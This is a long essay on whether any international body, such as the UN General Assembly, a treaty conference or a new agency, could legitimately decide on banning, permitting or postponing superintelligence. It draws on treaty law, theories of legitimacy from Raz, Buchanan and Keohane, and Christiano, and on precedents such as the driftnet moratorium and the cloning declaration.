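# Whether any international body could legitimately decide on superintelligence

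## What would be decided, and what makes a decision binding on states

AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet demonstrated one. Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build one, and some of their heads have said publicly that the result could be a catastrophe for everyone. Each government can regulate the companies in its territory. International organisations have only the powers that states gave them, and states gave most of those powers decades before anyone treated superintelligence as a practical concern.

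Whether such an organisation could decide the matter is partly a legal question and partly a moral one. The legal question is whether any existing rule gives it the power to bind states, which lawyers call legal authority. The moral question is whether it would have the right to make a decision that others have reason to respect even when they disagree with it, which philosophers call normative legitimacy. An organisation can easily have one without the other. It may have the legal power to issue an order that most of the world has good reason to resent, or it may be trusted by most of the world but have the power only to advise.

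### Two meanings of one word

Definitions of superintelligence differ. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building such a system for now, and they have drafted a treaty to do this. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of the US Congress, uses a much broader definition. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A lawyer could argue that the best models of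 2026 already meet the first of these tests, but could not credibly argue that they meet Scher and colleagues' definition. If an assembly voted for "a ban on superintelligence" without choosing between the two definitions, it would be unclear which systems were banned.

A cruder confusion dates from 22 September 2026, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents should replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. It also gave the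 president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress could enact one, and the order puts no duty on private companies.

Official American usage has begun to follow. In November, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a story from the government broadcaster VOA, used both "SI" and "AI" for the same technology. The story was about an unwritten understanding between Trump and China's Xi Jinping that humans must take part in military decisions.

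The renaming is most confusing on the question of what Washington thinks about international control. The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers* reports that Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence. The next day his adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the line to the Security Council, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Kratsios was rejecting global control of all AI, including superintelligence in the older sense, but his statement should not be read as a considered position on that narrower subject.

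### What a verdict would settle

Here, a verdict is a single decision, meant to bind everyone, on whether anyone may build superintelligence. The decision could be to forbid this, permit it, permit it on conditions, or postpone.

The bill by Sanders and Casar has the first form, though only for one country. It would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying such a system. Scher and colleagues want a postponement, potentially of decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in late 2025 asking for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The British government's plan of 30 November 2026 comes closer to permission on conditions. According to *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, it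 would have states agree that humans must be able to intervene when a system strays, that developers must report risks and incidents, and that independent experts must have access to evaluate models. It does not aim to stop development. Fewer people propose plain permission, since it is roughly what the world has already. No treaty forbids a state to build superintelligence, and a state may generally do as it likes where international law has no rule, so building it is permitted by default, though nobody ever voted to permit it.

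Postponement and conditional permission can look alike on paper, but only postponement requires a second decision and someone with the power to make it. Under conditional permission, a developer that meets the conditions may go ahead. Under postponement, no developer may go ahead until the person or body with that power decides that the time has come.

Several other acts resemble a verdict but have less force or a narrower subject. A state can ignore a recommendation without breaking any law. The "Manchester" charter that Britain hopes to win from the G20, a group of large economies, is still a proposal, and its common principles might never become more than a recommendation. An inspection finding is a statement of fact, for instance that a data centre has more chips than its owner declared, and it relies on a rule that somebody else made. A national law is binding and can carry severe penalties.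 The bill from Sanders and Casar would send violators to prison for up to 20 years. But a national law mostly applies only within the country's borders, which is why their bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere.

Technical standards are harder to keep separate from the decision itself. A standard fixes how to measure or test something, and in principle it leaves open whether anyone may build it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty combines the two. It measures AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used, and would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Postponing a system that does not exist would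 therefore mean prohibiting training on a scale that companies had already reached, and whoever set the threshold would be making much of the decision. Scher and colleagues defend a low threshold by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

### Why the question is live

AI developers have helped to raise the issue. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown in 2026, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. At a Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Arab News. It is unclear how much outside control the companies would accept. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the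 accord that six of their chief executives signed with Trump that month as voluntary and based largely on audits. Governments openly disagree. The Straits Times reported that before the General Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, a call that neither the United States nor China endorsed. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Kratsios had already stated the American position in New York, saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator."

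### How this differs from ordinary regulation

Most regulation relies on correcting mistakes. A drug agency, for example, can withdraw its approval after doctors report harm. Scher and colleagues argue that this would not work for superintelligence, because humanity could not recall a system capable of permanently disempowering it. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. These numbers are guesses, since there are no past cases to count, and Scher and colleagues write as advocates. Still, their argument depends only on the chance being more than negligible and the harm being permanent, and few of the people building these systems deny both.

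A ban is easier to undo than extinction, but it would also do lasting harm. If superintelligence would have cured some diseases, people would die of them during a thirty-year postponement. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think it would create fewer than the present course. Trump gives weight only to the harms of restriction and says that he will not let rules destroy the technology's potential.

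The decision would also affect people who have no part in making it. Most people live in countries without a leading AI developer, but they would still suffer in a catastrophe or benefit from new cures. Their governments do not all see the danger in the same way. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan, Goldberg describes sharp differences between developed and developing countries over what makes AI risky.

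Very few states could carry out a halt. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This suggests that the two governments could halt most of the work for a while but would need other states to make the halt last. It also suggests that the other states could not stop the leading laboratories without those two, even if they all voted to.

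### How a rule comes to bind a state

Unlike a country, the world has no legislature. States are legally equal, and with few exceptions a rule binds a state only if that state has accepted it in some form. A state can accept a rule in three ways.

The simplest way to bind states is a treaty. Governments negotiate and adopt a text, and those that support it sign. Signing usually commits a state only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a domestic vote. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force, and each party must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Treaties generally place duties on states, but companies build AI. A treaty against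 superintelligence would therefore stop a laboratory's work only if the state that governs the laboratory passed a law or used its existing powers to do so.

Any stage can fail, including the first. The UN has discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control since 2013. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those countries' support created no law because there was no text to ratify.

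The second route is custom. When states generally behave in a certain way because they think the law requires it, the practice becomes a rule that binds states without any signature. Custom is poorly suited to superintelligence because states have no general practice of refraining from developing it, and a company that pauses for its own reasons does not create one. Many lawyers also hold that a state is not bound by a customary rule if it objects clearly and consistently while the rule is forming. The American statements of September 2026 are the sort of objection a government would later cite.

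The third route is a delegated decision. States join a treaty that sets up a body and promise to obey its decisions. They consent once, at the start, before anyone knows what those decisions will be. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. A state can therefore be bound by a decision it voted against, because it consented to the treaty. The body has only the powers in its founding treaty, and decisions outside those powers bind nobody, however large the majority.

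### States that stay out

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not joined it, unless that state agrees to them. This rule is in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard code on the subject. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on such a duty only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. The rule rests on the equality of states, because two governments that could bind a third without its consent would have authority over it.

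The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, applied the principle in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea floor with West Germany by a method set out in a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but never ratified. The Court held that the method did not bind West Germany as treaty law and had not become custom. It said a treaty rule could become custom quickly only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform and included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For a rule on superintelligence, those states would surely include the United States and China.

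A treaty that 190 states ratified and the United States did not would leave an American laboratory legally as free as before. The parties could use trade restrictions or offers of shared technology to persuade a state outside the treaty to join, and Scher and colleagues plan for both. They also expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would draw in nearly everyone else. Reluctant states would be joining because of pressure and interest, and the treaty would bind each of them only once it joined.

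### The bodies that might decide

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations on a matter like this. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that all UN members must carry out, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision by voting against it.

A conference of the parties is the regular meeting of the states that have joined a treaty. It supervises the treaty and may develop its rules, so a conference of the parties for superintelligence would first need a treaty. The International Seabed Authority manages the minerals of the deep ocean floor on behalf of humankind, which makes it the nearest working example of a body that acts as trustee for everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep their promises, and people who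 propose a new AI agency often use it as their model.

Some proposals would give the decision to a new body. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would place their treaty under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The states with the power to stop superintelligence might also impose their choice on the rest without any organisation. The last option is a world government, which nobody has ever created and which would not need each state's consent to each rule.

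## What it means for an international body to decide legitimately

The losing side in a vote by any of these bodies might run laboratories or command armies. Whether they would have any reason to accept the result, apart from fear of the winners, depends on what gives the body its right to decide. Philosophers and political scientists have debated this for decades, mostly with trade and climate in mind, and which bodies seem fit to decide on superintelligence depends on which of their answers one accepts.

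### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call an international organisation legitimate may mean that it has legal authority, that it has the right to rule (normative legitimacy), or only that governments or the public believe it has that right (sociological legitimacy). Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, observe that disputes are usually about normative legitimacy. People who disagree about the World Trade Organization, for example, know that opinions differ and are arguing about whose opinion is right.

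The UN Commission on Human Rights had legal authority but little other legitimacy. Some of its 53 elected members were notorious for abusing human rights, and in 2003 Libya held the chair. The Commission kept its legal powers while its reputation collapsed, and in 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for a smaller council to replace it. People can also accept rulers who have no right to rule. Many Europeans once believed that God had appointed their kings. The belief gave those kings sociological legitimacy, but few people now think it gave them a right to rule.

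If a body has the right to rule, its decisions give people a reason to comply whether or not they think the decisions are good. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, gives the example of a promise to meet someone for lunch, which creates a duty to turn up that would not otherwise exist. A decision on superintelligence would have to create reasons of this kind, since it would most need to restrain the governments that thought it mistaken.

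Buchanan and Keohane set a slightly weaker standard. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and everyone else must have moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. They do not require a duty to obey every rule or a right to use force, because international organisations seldom claim either. They also do not require institutions to be just, because people disagree too much about what justice is, and refusing to support institutions until they are just would mean giving up one of the main ways of making the world more just.

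### Consent of states

The traditional view in international law is that an organisation gets its right to rule from the consent of states. Buchanan and Keohane call this the pedigree view. An organisation is legitimate if states set it up by the recognised legal procedures, and a stricter version also requires states to reaffirm their consent from time to time. The pedigree view makes normative legitimacy much the same as legal authority, but there is a moral argument for it. Christiano points out that the state is still the most important way for ordinary people to hold large-scale power to account. In a treaty negotiation, their own government is the only participant they can vote out.

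The main objection to the pedigree view, on which an international body gets its legitimacy from the consent of states, is that many people cannot vote out their own government. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on, so its signature cannot confer any. To the defense that requiring every state's consent still protects weak states from strong ones, they reply that it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside international institutions than inside them. They add that a weak state's consent may be barely voluntary. Staying out of the WTO would do a small country so much economic harm that its decision to join is weak evidence that it approves. Scher and colleagues would put trade pressure on states that stayed out of their superintelligence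 treaty, and a small exporter might likewise sign to avoid the economic harm.

Some defenders of state consent no longer claim that consent alone makes international law legitimate. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, calls that argument "long discredited" and defends consent on democratic grounds instead. In a related article, Besson argues that a state's consent counts only if the state respects basic political equality at home and its consent is free, fair and informed.

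The right to refuse a treaty protects a state from rules it dislikes, but not from what other states do. If the United States declined to join a ban on superintelligence, other countries would bear whatever risk American laboratories created, and they would not have been asked for their consent.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting another person's will to their own. In *The Problem of Authority*, he restates and defends the answer he gave years earlier, which he called the service conception. According to Cyr's *Functional and Existential Authorities* (2015), debates about political authority now tend to centre on this conception.

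Raz argues that someone else's directions have authority over people when following them would help those people act better on reasons they already have than working out each case themselves. A patient who wants to recover, for example, usually does better to take the dose that the pharmacist prescribes than to guess, and so should follow the directions instead of weighing the matter afresh each time. Raz makes an exception for matters on which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Even a reliable adviser has no authority there. Most people would put the choice of a spouse in this class.

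Superintelligence looks at first like a good case for such an authority. Every government has reason to avoid a catastrophe, but a government that slowed its laboratories alone might merely hand the lead to a rival within months. Each government can act well on its reason for caution only if the others do too, and a common authority could bring that about. But the authority would have to be able to make governments comply. Raz accepts that a political authority generally needs effective power to be legitimate, because it cannot coordinate people if nobody follows its directions.

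Most of Raz's moderate critics say political authority also requires a bond between ruler and ruled, such as consent or shared membership of a community. Suppose the world's best AI safety researchers formed a committee, and governments would in fact do better by obeying it. On Raz's account, the committee would seem to have authority over people who had never heard of it, provided it also had the power to exercise that authority. This may be acceptable for setting the dose of a drug, but it is harder to accept for deciding whether humanity should build something more capable than itself. Many people would say they have a right to decide that question even if they decide badly.

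On Raz's account, a body can also have more authority over some subjects than others, because the test applies to each separately. A government with no AI expertise would gain much by deferring to an international body. One with the leading laboratories in its territory might reasonably think it understood the dangers better than the body did. The body's claim to authority would therefore be weakest over the states whose obedience mattered most, except to the extent that they too needed a way to stop racing each other. An international body couldn't settle the point by its record either, because no one has yet had to decide a question like this.

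### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of legitimacy that people with different ideas of justice could share. Their test, the Complex Standard, has three parts.

The first condition for legitimacy is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though not all of them need to consent. For example, an institution created to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected to it.

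The second part concerns conduct. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its behaviour roughly matches its declared goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's example of a failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision in the 1990s to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that UN overseers did not follow their own accountability procedures.

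The third part is about information. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an institution meets the conditions on conduct, but they can tell whether it answers their questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where a seller who won't let a mechanic look at the engine gives the buyer good reason to think the car is bad. An institution must therefore justify its more important policies in public and release enough information for independent groups to check them. It must also let people challenge the terms of its accountability, including whom it answers to. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and more accountability of that sort would only entrench the problem.

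Democratic states could satisfy the first part of the standard without China, which is not a democracy. But a halt to superintelligence development without China would probably fail the condition of benefit, because Chinese laboratories would carry on. The states that give a body its moral standing would therefore differ in part from those it needs to do any good. The body would also have trouble being open, because its inspectors would learn how laboratories train their models, and publishing all of that might help others build superintelligence. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable, so a body that kept some of this secret could still be legitimate.

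The more serious objection is that the standard was designed for a different kind of institution. It was deliberately set lower than the bar philosophers set for states, on the ground that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. A body that closed data centres by force would be acting as a state does, and would have to meet the higher bar. The standard also relies on critics exposing faults and institutions revising their goals over time. That works for lending rules and tariffs, but if a body permitted a superintelligence and the result was catastrophic, there might be nobody left to revise anything.

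### Christiano's democratic account

Christiano starts from state consent and asks how it would have to change to give individuals something like an equal say. He makes four changes. The states that consent must be highly representative of their people. Experts may help make the rules, so long as they genuinely pursue the aims the states have set. States must negotiate as equals, without force, fraud, or the pressure that comes from very unequal wealth and arms. And states lose part of their freedom to refuse when everyone is morally required to pursue the aim.

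Christiano keeps the requirement of consent for practical reasons. He rejects decision by a majority of states because a small country's vote would count as much as a huge one's, which would make individuals unequal. But if China and Vietnam instead made their joint rules by a single vote of all their people, the Chinese could always outvote the Vietnamese, and Vietnam could lose control of institutions that took generations to build. He also thinks that states remain the best available means of securing justice for the people inside them, and that outsiders could easily undermine this by imposing unworkable laws.

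The last of the four changes matters most here. Christiano's list of morally required aims includes international security and the avoidance of global environmental catastrophe. He does not mention superintelligence, but preventing human extinction seems to belong on the list. A state may refuse to join a treaty that pursues such an aim only if it can give reasons that others could reasonably share. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, adds that it must propose a feasible alternative. It may not refuse on irrational grounds, such as rejecting what 97% of well-informed scientists believe, or in order to profit from other states' restraint, or to hold out for a rival scheme if this would defeat the common effort. Other states may pressure a government that refuses on such grounds, and perhaps even coerce it.

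Far fewer than 97% of AI experts agree that superintelligence would be disastrous, so a government might be within its rights to refuse on the grounds that the danger is speculative, if it offered another way of dealing with the risk. It would not be within its rights to refuse so that its own companies could win while others held back. Governments have mixed motives and state only the respectable ones. Christiano leaves it to the community of states to judge whether a refusal is reasonable, and many of those states would have an interest in the answer.

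David Álvarez, one of the philosophers to whom Christiano was replying, raises a deeper worry, that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and so neglect everyone else's interests, as their record on climate and foreign aid suggests. If that bias is built in, the consent of democratic states cannot represent the interests of the whole world. Álvarez argues in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that Christiano underestimates the constraints that international legitimacy places on national democracies. Christiano concedes that the failures are egregious and that his account is missing a piece, but denies that the bias is inevitable. He says voters can care about foreigners, as some Vietnam War protesters did. He also admits that his condition of fair negotiation cannot be fully met while wealth gives some states so much more bargaining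 power than others.

### A say for everyone affected

Several of these arguments rest on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision seriously affects should have a say in making it. It appeals to people who think that national borders are a poor guide to who should vote on what. *Outer edges and inner edges* (Shapiro and Hacker-Cordón, 1999) describes the problem that the principle tries to solve. Majority rule cannot settle who gets to vote, because somebody has to answer that question before anyone votes.

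The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply to ordinary decisions. A new bakery affects the old one across the street, but the old bakery's owner has no right to vote on whether the new one opens. People also often can't tell whom a decision will affect until they have made it. That second problem almost entirely disappears with superintelligence, because its benefits and dangers would reach even countries without an AI industry. Nearly everyone alive would have a claim to be heard, whatever the outcome. So would people not yet born, who cannot vote, and the principle does not settle who should speak for them.

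A claim to be heard is less than an equal vote in a world assembly. Buchanan and Keohane reject the demand for global democracy because the conditions for it are missing. No worldwide public habitually discusses common problems, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. They think openness to outside critics serves some of the same values as democracy. This is a real concession to outsiders, but a critic who can publish objections has much less power than a voter who can remove the decision-makers.

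### The case for leaving it to national democracies

Those who think that only national institutions can legitimately decide such a question can argue in five steps:

1. Nobody has the right to impose a decision of this size on people who cannot control those who make it.
2. People control decision-makers when they can follow the issue, choose who decides and remove them afterwards.
3. Citizens of a working democracy can do this to their own government.
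4. They cannot do it to an international organisation, and probably never will.
5. Therefore only national institutions answerable to voters may decide.

The best-known defence of the fourth step is the political scientist Robert Dahl's *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), which concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Dahl observed that citizens have little influence over foreign policy even in well-established democracies, since few follow it closely and officials do most of the bargaining. He argued that an international organisation would be even harder for citizens to control, because it is further from them and serves many peoples with different interests. Dahl did not take the fifth step. He allowed that an undemocratic organisation might be worth having, so long as people counted the loss of democracy against it.

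The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a different argument for national institutions in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so it owes them a justification that treats them as equals. In Nagel's view, international organisations are bargains between governments and do not rule individuals in this way, so the demands of justice arise inside states. Cohen and Sabel, in their reply *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, summarise this view as the claim that outside the state there is no justice. But *The Problem of Global Justice* is mostly about the distribution of wealth and opportunity, and Nagel accepts that everyone owes basic humanitarian duties to everyone else, which surely include not exposing foreigners to a serious risk of death. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts Nagel's premise about authority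 and argues that bodies such as the WTO now exercise enough of it for the demands of justice to apply to them.

The five steps can be disputed at several points. Democracies routinely let people whom voters cannot remove, such as judges and central bankers, make binding decisions. Moravcsik, in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, uses this to argue that critics hold international organisations to a standard that no democracy meets. The third step is also doubtful in this case. Voters in the United States have not chosen whether their companies should build superintelligence, and the main federal instrument so far is a voluntary accord between the president and six chief executives.

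But the worst difficulty is in the move from the fourth step to the fifth. If one country's elected government lets a company build superintelligence, it is deciding for billions of foreigners who cannot follow its deliberations, choose its members or remove them. By the first step, it has no right to do this. A defender of national democracy may rightly answer that most large policies affect foreigners. When the American central bank raises interest rates, for example, borrowers in poor countries suffer. But their own governments can usually do something about it, and the harm passes. Foreign governments could do little about a superintelligence that had escaped control.

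The defender does better to accept the point and reply that an international body would be worse. Foreigners have no control over Washington, but neither Americans nor foreigners would have much control over a global regulator. This is a serious argument, and probably the best reason behind the American government's refusal to accept one. But it isn't enough to establish the fifth step. It gives a national legislature good standing to forbid superintelligence in its own territory, where the burden falls mostly on its own voters, but no standing to accept the risk on everybody else's behalf. If international bodies lack that standing too, nobody may have it.

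The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that writers on AI governance tend to judge it by its results and neglect how people make the decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short of it. No international organisation could meet that minimum if it meant democracy in Dahl's full sense, but some might if it meant something nearer to Christiano's fair agreement between representative states. Erman and Furendal also warn that handing certain decisions to AI systems would damage legitimacy. This applies to postponement, because whoever eventually has to judge that a superintelligence is safe may have to rely on other AI systems.

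### Four tests

These accounts differ on the source of a right to decide, but together they suggest judging any body that might issue a verdict by its mandate, representativeness, ability to secure compliance, and accountability. Its mandate, which comes from the consent of states, is the matters its founding treaty allows it to act on and the acts it allows. Its representativeness is how far its voting members speak for the people its decision affects, which matters for Christiano's account and the all-affected principle. Its ability to secure compliance is whether it can get states and companies to do as it decides, by its own means or by calling on others. Raz's account needs this because an ineffective authority does its subjects no service, and Buchanan and Keohane's needs it because an ineffective institution brings no benefit. Its accountability is whether anyone can get the information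 to judge its conduct against some standard and impose a penalty when it fails.

The table shows which accounts make each of these a necessary condition.

| Account | Mandate | Representativeness | Ability to secure compliance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | Yes | No | No | Only where states must renew their consent |
| Raz | No | No | Yes | No |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Presumed | Presumed, through democratic states | Presumed, as part of benefit | Yes |
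| Christiano | Yes, unless a refusal is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes, through states |
| All-affected principle | No | Yes | No | No |
| National democracy | Yes, from voters | Yes, of its own citizens | No | Yes, through elections |

Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their conditions on conduct it meets, and the more fully it meets them. They allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two of these conditions and still be legitimate, but only if there were no feasible alternative, the prospect without it were grim enough, and there were reason to think it had the means and the will to correct its faults.

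People who want an emergency halt to superintelligence could appeal to this exception, and given their view of the danger, the first two requirements are easy to meet. But governments that seize emergency powers usually make the same argument, and many have been slow to give the powers back. The requirement that the institution be able and willing to correct itself therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and a body created in a hurry would have had little chance to show that it could do so.

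## The General Assembly: every state has a vote, but resolutions only recommend

The UN General Assembly looks strongest on representativeness of the four tests, since nearly every government has a seat and none has more than one vote. It also has the widest mandate of any existing body, but on almost every subject it can only make recommendations.

### What the Charter allows

Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it to member states or the Security Council. The Charter covers peace, economic cooperation, health and human rights, so superintelligence almost certainly falls within its scope. More specifically, Article 11 lets the Assembly consider principles of disarmament, Article 13 has it start studies and encourage the development of international law, and Article 14 lets it recommend peaceful ways to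 resolve any situation likely to harm the general welfare.

A government would have only weak grounds to object under Article 2(7), which forbids the UN to intervene in domestic matters. A recommendation about what its companies build is hardly an intervention, and foreigners would share the danger. Article 12 is more of an obstacle, because it bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. In practice, though, the two bodies have long worked on the same crises at the same time, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 2004.

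The Assembly's main power to bind members is over money. Under Article 17 it approves the UN's budget and sets each member's share, currently 22% for the United States and about 20% for China. A state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly could therefore oblige the United States to help pay for a study of superintelligence, though it could not oblige anyone to act on the findings.

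Article 18 gives each member one vote. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds. Both majorities are counted among members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a two-thirds majority would take 129 votes.

In 1950, after Soviet vetoes had blocked the Security Council over the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. It allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. If a state has already broken the peace, these measures may include armed force. In 1956 the Assembly used the procedure to call for a ceasefire at Suez and to send peacekeepers, whom Egypt agreed to admit. Britain and France withdrew,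 largely because the United States would not support the pound until they did. In 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

If the United States vetoed a Security Council decision against superintelligence, the General Assembly could recommend that members stop supplying American laboratories. This would give political cover to governments that wanted to stop, but it probably would not release them from their trade agreements, and other governments could keep supplying the laboratories.

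The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban in Geneva, where negotiators worked by consensus, so supporters took the text to New York and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not entered into force, because some of the states that must ratify it first have not done so.

### How far a recommendation can go

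In the 1980s, fishing fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used driftnets in the Pacific, some more than 40 kilometres long. The nets also killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In 1989 the Assembly recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas from mid-1992, with an exception for regions where the states concerned could show by sound joint analysis that conservation measures worked. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fish, much as a postponement of superintelligence would put it on those who wanted to build it. In December 1991 the Assembly dropped the exception and called, without a vote, for a full moratorium by the end of 1992. The three fleets largely stopped on time, but some Italian boats kept using the nets in the Mediterranean for years.

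The vote would have achieved much less without American trade law. Congress had threatened to close the American market to fish from countries whose boats kept using driftnets, and Japan, which had resisted the ban, gave way shortly before the 1991 vote. Taiwan complied even though it had no seat in the Assembly. It helped that the fleets were few, that aircraft could see the nets, and that each of the three economies valued access to the American market far more than its squid catch. With superintelligence, the United States would be one of the two countries that most needed restraining. It could still put pressure on third countries, but no country has similar leverage over it.

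The Assembly's declaration on human cloning had much less effect. Almost every government opposed cloning to produce babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which several governments allowed. In 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. The Assembly never agreed on a treaty, and in March 2005 it adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", which each side could interpret in its own way.

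Britain voted against the declaration and kept licensing research. The United States had pushed hardest for a broad prohibition and voted for the declaration, but its own law did not change. Congress never passed the ban, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. By insisting on a broad prohibition, supporters also lost the narrow treaty they could probably have had. A resolution on superintelligence could lose support in the same way if it used the broader of the two definitions. A ban on any system as good as a human at many tasks would lose governments that might support a ban on systems far beyond human ability.

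The Assembly can also put legal questions to the International Court of Justice, whose answers are advisory. In December 1994 it asked, by 78 votes to 43 with 38 abstentions, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against asking. In 1996 the judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether doing so would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion, but thirty years later nine states have nuclear weapons.

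In the same opinion the Court said that an Assembly resolution can be evidence that states regard something as a legal rule, depending on its content and how they adopted it. The Assembly had been declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but so many states voted against these resolutions or abstained that the judges found no rule. An Assembly declaration against superintelligence would face the same problem if the United States opposed it.

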